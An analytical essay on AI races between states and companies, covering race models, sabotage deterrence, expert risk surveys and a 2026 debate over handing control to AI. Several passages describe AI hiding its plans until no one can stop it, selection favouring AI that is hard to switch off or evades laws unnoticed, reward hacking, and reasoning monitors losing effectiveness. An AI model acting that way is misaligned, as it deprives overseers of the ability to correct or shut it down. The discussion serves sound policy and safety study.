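In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests judging what a leader could do in that time by asking what materials each route to dominance needs, how long it takes and how others could counter it.

Hacking needs the least material, only a computer. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hackers shutting down whole militaries, and current models make part of this plausible. Goldstein says Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company kept from general release in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. But defenders can use the same ability to find and fix their own weaknesses, and an army that loses its networks can often restore them. An attacker would probably have to follow a cyberattack quickly with physical force to gain lasting control.

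Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead in military technology is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

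That comparison depends on how much AI speeds up other research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a lead of two to three years does equal 20 to 30 years of technology. But a lead of four months equals little more than three years of technology, so Aschenbrenner's stronger claim that "mere months" could be decisive requires much faster progress or a weapon that works almost immediately. The coalition also fought with equipment it had already built and troops it had already trained, whereas a leader with only the designs for better weapons would use up some of its lead making them.

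Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by tracking submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles and building thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. He cites Israel and its allies, who stopped 99% of a 300-missile Iranian attack. If those missiles had been nuclear, however, the three that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. An attacker would need a near-perfect defence, could not test it fully in advance, and might face an adversary that fires first because it fears losing its deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a lesser outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which one side has the advantage in everything short of nuclear war. This seems easier to achieve, and it would still give other states a strong reason to worry.

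The economic route is slower. Aschenbrenner thinks that robots and automated factories could raise growth to tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster one will be 26% larger after one year, which is too small a lead to dominate the other. After ten years it will be about ten times as large, but its rivals will have had a decade to copy its methods, restrict its supplies or form an alliance against it.

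A company starts from a much lower point. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that a project with a budget of a billion dollars would not need to outproduce the whole world if it could, for example, overpower the main armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even if AI made the project 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought such a company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize everyone else's. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

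Participants in the same discussion also argued over the conquistadors. A few hundred Spaniards brought down two empires, which seems to show what a small group can do with better technology, though they were also helped by diseases to which they were immune and by the many local people who joined them because they resented their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that an AI might take power in a similar way, by advising one human faction against the others. Alliances could therefore help the leader in AI as well as hold it back.

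All these routes also assume that the winner controls its own AI. Bostrom considers the possibility that the AI itself holds the decisive advantage and hides its plans until no one, including its sponsor, can stop it. According to Amadori and colleagues, the main difference between people who expect one side to dominate and people who expect AI to escape control is how confident they are that humans can control it.

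### Building AI or buying it

Most institutions can buy their AI from whoever is ahead, and few could build the best systems themselves. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computer clusters to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power. A hospital or retailer that buys a good model can spend the rest of its money on making the model useful. However, the supplier or its government can cut off access.

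On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone.

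According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and disagreed that this justified recalling the model. American export controls had previously focused on chips and the tools used to make them. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

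On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

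The order shows that a government can cut off foreign customers within hours, but it is weaker evidence that governments will do so to win a race, since the stated concern was security. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a customer that could switch to one of them lost only the difference between the best model and the next best, for less than three weeks. That loss might not matter much to a retailer, but a bank could suffer serious damage if criminals were attacking it with a better model.

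Many buyers can protect themselves without developing a frontier model. They can keep contracts with suppliers in different countries, or run a model on their own computers if its developer has published it. An intelligence service that needs the best model available has fewer options.

Even a friendly supplier may refuse to allow some uses of its AI. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and LBC reports that the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. A state that builds its own AI avoids such disputes, but it still depends on foreign suppliers if it imports its chips. Goldstein notes that TSMC in Taiwan dominates semiconductor manufacturing. China has worked to make its own chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chip gave two to three times less performance for the money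 than a comparable Nvidia chip, but thought that China could afford the difference because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

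## The view that racing defeats its own purpose

People who think racing defeats its own purpose argue that, even if the prize for winning is enormous, racing makes it harder to keep and may ruin everyone, including the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, fear of losing may lead to war, and the winner may lose control of its own AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new. Losing control means that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

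### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how a race could end in such a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
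- *µ* (mu) sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting precautions gains them little.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

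Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader took every precaution, it would score 0.4, and the follower could win by choosing a safety level of 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.0. The follower could match that score only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain and leave it nothing to gain. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

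Now suppose enmity is 0.5. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.8, for a score of 0.6. The follower could still win by choosing a safety level just below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to it. But letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

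Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

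More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. Less obviously, so does knowing where teams stand in the race. A team that knows it is weak gambles on safety because it has little chance otherwise, and teams that know they are close gamble because a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams face a 67% chance of disaster when they know both teams' capabilities, compared with 78% when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

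The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead is safe, since a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win. But the model assigns leads by chance, while real teams have to race for them, and their rivals respond. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is too pessimistic where customers pay for reliable AI or where a safety technique also makes the product work better.

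### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If A's score is higher than B's by some lead, then:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.718^(−*m* × lead))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, A wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. High decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state is more willing to give up safety when doing so is likely to bring victory.

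Luck also affects whether information makes the race more dangerous. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, it becomes more dangerous at an *m* of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. The race is still at least as safe when states know nothing, even about themselves, as it is with private knowledge, but governments can't choose to be unaware of what they can build.

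They illustrate the model with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, American scientists began working faster and in secret. If AI research follows the same pattern, the pressure to cut corners will grow as the way to automate it becomes clearer.

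Their missile example is less convincing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. This accurate information did not end the build-up, and the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. The model is also about accidents in developing a technology, whereas the main danger of those missiles was war.

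Being behind does not always make a state reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### The Manhattan Trap

These models take the race as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a state should enter it. Their title refers to calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They grant the two assumptions behind those calls: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

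If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see a rival's project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Keeping the research secret would increase this danger, because a country that can't keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to use force. If its spies can steal the research, it keeps pace and the rival gains nothing by racing.

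Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the leader would not have the time that Aschenbrenner wants it to spend on safety work.

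If the same assumptions hold, losing control of the AI is also more likely and more harmful. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast, as Bostrom also thought, and that leaves little time to test whether methods of control still work on each new system. An AI able to defeat every rival army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

Even a winner that kept control of its AI might lose what it was trying to protect. The few people in command of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship would then apply to the United States as well as to China.

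This argument is strong against anyone whose reason for racing is that the winner would dominate the world. It is much weaker against a government that wants somewhat better AI than its rivals have for its factories, hospitals and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that aim and think a state can pursue it without racing to superintelligence. The two are hard to separate if the same companies, models and data centres serve both.

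### Two versions of the choice

Some advocates of racing accept that it is dangerous but think nobody can avoid it. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
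|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gets A 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B has the same incentive, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the choice is really a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Their numbers differ from the first table only in what a state gains by racing while the other holds back:

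| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does better by racing if B races. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do.

The first game becomes the second if the players believe that winning alone carries too great a risk of disaster. Suppose a state values victory at 12 and losing control of its AI at −88. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10%, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 88 = 2, as in the second table. Any chance above 2% would make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, which is worth 10. An escaped AI would also harm the state that held back, so the risk lowers the value of every outcome in which anyone races. If it lowers them all by about the same amount, racing is still the better response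 to a rival that races.

A state that holds this belief may still race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and considers that just as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer. Inspections that cut the 20% chance to 5% would make holding back look safer.

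How much a state needs to trust its rival depends on how bad being left behind would be. With the numbers in the second table, A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will also hold back is more than one in nine. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But if holding back alone were worth −20 to A instead of 0, A would need to be about 72% sure that B would hold back too. A government that believes its rival would gain complete dominance may well assign a value that low, unless it thinks a mutual race would be nearly as bad.

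*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how much harm the states think a catastrophe would do. If they expect little harm, both race. If they expect more, they face the trust problem of the stag hunt, in which each wants to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. If they expect very great harm, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing becomes easier if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

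Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI is rising, and cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But they concede that conditions for a pause currently appear limited. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model depends on what governments believe, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who do so have less reason to start a war over it but also less reason to fear losing control, so they may see an ordinary technology race as a prisoner's dilemma.

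### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments do not trust each other, threats might hold them back. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without bringing about its own ruin. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and could go as far as bombing data centres. This prospect would deter every state from trying. The paper argues that the threat already exists, since AI projects are relatively easy to damage, and that governments should make it clearer and more stable.

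Rivals would first have to detect the project. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on espionage and also suggest inspections, with AI helping to check a project without revealing its secrets. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Katzke and Futerman warn that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Satellite images also cannot show whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside a building.

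It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable uses of AI, and they treat fully automated AI research as especially threatening. But AI companies approach full automation gradually, and each step can look like ordinary product development. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly, but by then sabotage might come too late. Some vagueness may help deterrence, because a government that does not know what would provoke an attack may be more cautious, though it could also provoke one by accident.

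Sabotage could also lead to war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states agree in advance which responses are milder and which are more severe, develop cyberattacks so that they need not use bombs, and build data centres far from cities. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a project, and if the attacks failed, a frightened government would have to choose between accepting defeat and using force. They also warn that an AI race could make a war over Taiwan more likely because of its chip factories.

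Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to respond to an attack that everyone can see. A state that uses sabotage must act before the feared weapon exists, based on a guess about what a rival's research will produce. That makes mistakes more likely on both sides, so the proposal is more convincing as a warning about how rivals may react to a bid for dominance than as a way to keep the peace.

### Does talk of a race create one?

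In a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is racing can alone start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks something similar could happen with AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that talk of a race between the United States and China for decisive superintelligence goes beyond the evidence and could help bring that race about. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely. However, he disputes that both countries are already racing for that advantage.

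American politicians and executives do talk this way. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A company can also benefit from race talk, because laws that slow it down then seem to help China.

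The usual reply is that the investments are real. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument against a ban on superintelligence. It cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that a ban in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

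Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company is serious about building very advanced AI, but not that the Chinese government wants to use superintelligence to dominate the world, or that the government would refuse a limit that also applied to the United States. Still, a government could take over a company's system, so American officials cannot ignore the investment just because its purpose is commercial. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a better reason to check what China is doing than to assume that it will hold back.

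### How dangerous experts think competition is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

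One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and use AI for an advantage and release unsafe systems as a result. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6%, with a margin of error from 12.0% to 21.6%. With practical and cost-effective safety measures, the estimate fell to about 7%.

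"Catastrophic" here includes any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and such losses would be far less severe than the end of humanity. The panel may also be more worried than most people who know the field, since some experts volunteered and each rated only the risks in their own area. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

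The large drop could mean that the experts consider competition easier to manage than some other dangers, although a risk that starts high can also fall further. The experts did not have to say which measures they had in mind or how to get rivals to adopt them. They were also not asked whether a country would be safer if it held back while its rival continued, which is the choice governments fear most.

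## The view that control of the contest passes to AI systems

Those who argue for racing and those who argue against it both assume that people decide what each competitor does. A third group doubts that this will last and expects competition to push institutions into giving more and more decisions to AI, until the outcome depends mainly on the AI systems.

### How delegation could spread

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the mechanism in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views rather than the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, invest money and manufacture goods better than human competitors who also use AI. If human involvement only slows this company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop intervening.

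The process would begin with an AI system that makes some kind of decision faster or better than staff do. Institutions that let it act without approval would outperform the rest, which would have to do the same or lose ground. People would keep the formal power to overrule the AI, but they couldn't check its decisions as fast as it made them, and any institution that slowed down to check would fall behind. The quality and behaviour of the AI systems would then largely determine who wins.

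Whether a firm earns more by delegating decisions to AI depends on the costs of delay, mistakes and human review. Suppose two firms trade electricity using the same AI system. A good trade earns $100 if the firm makes it at once, and 1% less for each minute of delay. The AI gets one trade in 100 wrong, and a bad trade loses $1,000. One firm lets the AI trade alone. The other requires a person to approve each trade, which takes ten minutes, costs $2 and catches 80% of the bad trades.

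| Per 100 trades | AI trades alone | A person approves each trade |
|---|---|---|
| Earned on good trades | $9,900 | $8,910 |
| Lost on bad trades | $1,000 | $200 |
| Cost of reviewers | $0 | $200 |
| Profit | $8,900 | $8,510 |

The firm without reviewers earns about 5% more, but small changes would reverse its advantage. Approval would pay if it took less than about six minutes, if the AI got more than about 1.5% of trades wrong, or if a bad trade cost nearly $1,500. In general, approval pays when:

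losses prevented > value lost through delay + cost of reviewers

Pressure to delegate to AI systems should be strong in cyber-defence, where minutes matter, and weak in bridge design, where a day's delay does little harm and an error can kill people.

Competition can also reward mistaken delegation. Suppose one trade in a million causes a $10 million loss that a reviewer would always prevent. Going without reviewers then costs a firm an average of $10 per trade and gains it only $3.90. But a firm has about a 90% chance of making 100,000 trades without such a loss. Over that period, most firms that dropped their reviewers would look more successful, and their rivals would copy them.

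Restoring human review might be difficult. A firm that makes 100,000 trades a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each trade. If it had dismissed its reviewers years earlier, it would have to recruit and train new ones while its competitors kept trading. Institutions sometimes remove human checks even without a rival, as Australian officials did with Robodebt to save money.

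Still, the owners of the electricity firm decide what the AI is for and can switch it off. To show that control has passed to the AI systems, people who hold this view also need to give a reason to think that the systems' behaviour will drift away from what people want, or that institutions will stop serving people.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, offered a reason to expect such a drift in 2023. He argued that natural selection could shape AI systems much as it shapes living things. He used three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out:

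- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** each new version resembles earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes. Web browsers, for example, differ from one another, each version builds on the last, and users prefer some to others. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost most of its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome.

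Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI system that is hard to remove from a company's daily operations will tend to stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn its owner more money. He argues that if companies choose AI by results, such traits will spread even though nobody set out to create them.

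How fast selection changes AI agents depends on how large an advantage the favoured agents have and how often people correct them. Suppose half of all AI agents follow a strict rule against breaking the law and half follow a lax rule against getting caught. If companies make 10% more copies of the lax agents than of the strict ones in each generation, the lax share rises to 72% after ten generations and 99% after fifty. But if developers also retrain one in ten of the lax agents to follow the strict rule in each generation, every 100 lax agents leave only 100 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 99 in the next, and their share shrinks. The lax agents therefore spread only if selection outpaces correction, and developers can correct only the behaviour they notice.

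Today's AI models meet all three conditions, at least loosely. They vary, although most customers choose among models from a handful of companies. Developers reuse code, data and methods from one model to the next and copy their rivals. Customers abandon models that perform worse. But people do the choosing, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and companies that want obedient AI can likewise reject models that disobey.

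Developers who select among AI systems, as breeders select among animals, have less control over traits they cannot see. They often train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct, so a model can earn rewards with answers that only look correct. Customers may also want traits that harm everyone else. A company that profits when its AI evades a regulation has little reason to replace it, however obedient the AI is to the company. Selection would become harder to direct if AI systems built their successors without people, because nobody would choose which systems to keep at each generation.

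### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control even if no AI system becomes selfish. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, so people would lose much of their influence if AI took over that work.

People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want to buy. In a hypothetical economy, workers account for 50 of the 100 units spent. AI-run businesses then raise total spending to 1,000, mostly by buying computing power, energy and machines from one another, while workers still spend 50. The workers are no poorer, but their share of spending has fallen from 50% to 5%, so companies have much less reason to make what they want. If the AI-run businesses also bid up the price of land and electricity, the workers will become poorer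 too.

A state needs people to pay taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army and police. This gives them some power even without elections, because they can strike, refuse to pay or refuse to shoot at protesters. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated police depends on its citizens much less, much as a government with large oil revenues can do without a broad tax base. The Chinese police agencies that Beraja and colleagues studied hired fewer officers after buying facial-recognition software.

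Cultures have depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write most texts and other AI systems read them, ideas that do people no good could spread. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the three kinds of loss to reinforce one another. Voters might normally use the state to restrain companies, for example, but this becomes harder if companies provide most of the state's revenue and AI shapes what voters believe.

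An EA Forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of this model but questions whether civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, since slave owners depended on their slaves' labour. Losing economic value does not always lead to neglect either. Democracies support many retired people, partly because they can vote and partly because others care about them. The argument is therefore more worrying for countries where citizens have little power except their labour. For democracies, it depends on whether votes still influence governments that no longer need workers.

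These arguments differ from the fear that an AI will seize power. In Bostrom's version of a takeover, an AI has goals of its own, hides them and acts once nobody can stop it. Gradual disempowerment could happen without hidden goals or a sudden attack, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Making AI reliably obedient would prevent a takeover, but it would not restore people's influence over an economy that no longer needed them. Selection has elements of both, because it could produce AI that escapes its owners' control or AI that obeys them at everyone else's expense.

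### Law, oversight and obedience

Law can remove some of the pressure to delegate. If a country required two competing electricity firms to have people approve their trades, neither would fall behind the other for doing so. Rival states have no common lawmaker to impose such a rule. Mills (2026) notes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Legally required approval can also become a formality. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each.

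AI could also make human oversight cheaper. Suppose a second AI system flags the riskiest tenth of the electricity trades, which includes 60% of the bad ones. A firm that reviews only those trades earns $9,266 per 100 trades, more than either of the original firms. Competition would then favour keeping people involved, though in fewer decisions.

This solution works only if the AI checker is trustworthy and people can understand its findings. Researchers now read the reasoning that a model writes out as it solves a problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects this method to become less effective, according to Business Today. More advanced models may do more of the computation without writing it down. AI checkers may therefore slow the loss of control, or they may only move it to a part of the system that fewer people examine.

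If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, the real competitors would arguably still be institutions, just as a war between two obedient armies is a war between governments. An AI could choose every move in a trade war without choosing the war's purpose. But moves and purposes are harder to separate when instructions are vague. An order to "increase our influence in the region" leaves much for the AI to decide, and leaders who can judge only the results may not know what they gave up to get them.

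### The handover debate of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI executives and writers began to argue in public over whether people should accept a handover of control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls the view that they should "handoverism". She quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. On her reading, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, with goals that matched theirs, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction.

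It is unclear how many people agree with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites one observer, Teslo, who estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Ball, who opposes handover, thinks that many people expect it without wanting it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable".

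On 25 November, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said people should reject even if it makes faster or better decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes the full reply, in which Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs from one that drives a car or designs a drug. Amodei favours much of this automation but may want limits on AI that builds more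 AI, and thinks society might need to slow some uses that threaten jobs.

Other executives reject handover too. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. In February, however, Altman had said that he ultimately wanted an AI to take over the leadership of OpenAI (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). Letting AI run a company is very different from letting it run a society, but Ball's mechanism starts with companies run by AI.

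Amodei criticised his competitors for a similar gap between words and products. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he called some of their talk of human agency "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they keep releasing products that automate more work. He also said that Anthropic's approach to automation was not fundamentally different from theirs. Williams doubts that Amodei opposes handover, while Mowshowitz finds that the reply matches Amodei's earlier public statements. With the public increasingly hostile to AI, every company has a reason to say it supports human control, so these statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do if a competitor gained by delegating more to AI.

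Some participants think competition would cause a handover of control to AI regardless of what executives want. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. Ball also thinks competition among companies drives the handover. Mowshowitz complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thinks every known way to keep people in charge of a superintelligence is either unstable or worse than handover, so he would not build a superintelligence.

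Those who would keep building have made several proposals:

- Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), along with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman has also said that companies must prepare for accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones.
- The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants AI monitoring to help people stay in control, and wants trustworthy AI systems to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and says that Barak does not know a good way to set one.
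- Apollo Research, which warns of the risks of a handover, wants the government to receive reports on how much of their AI development companies have automated.
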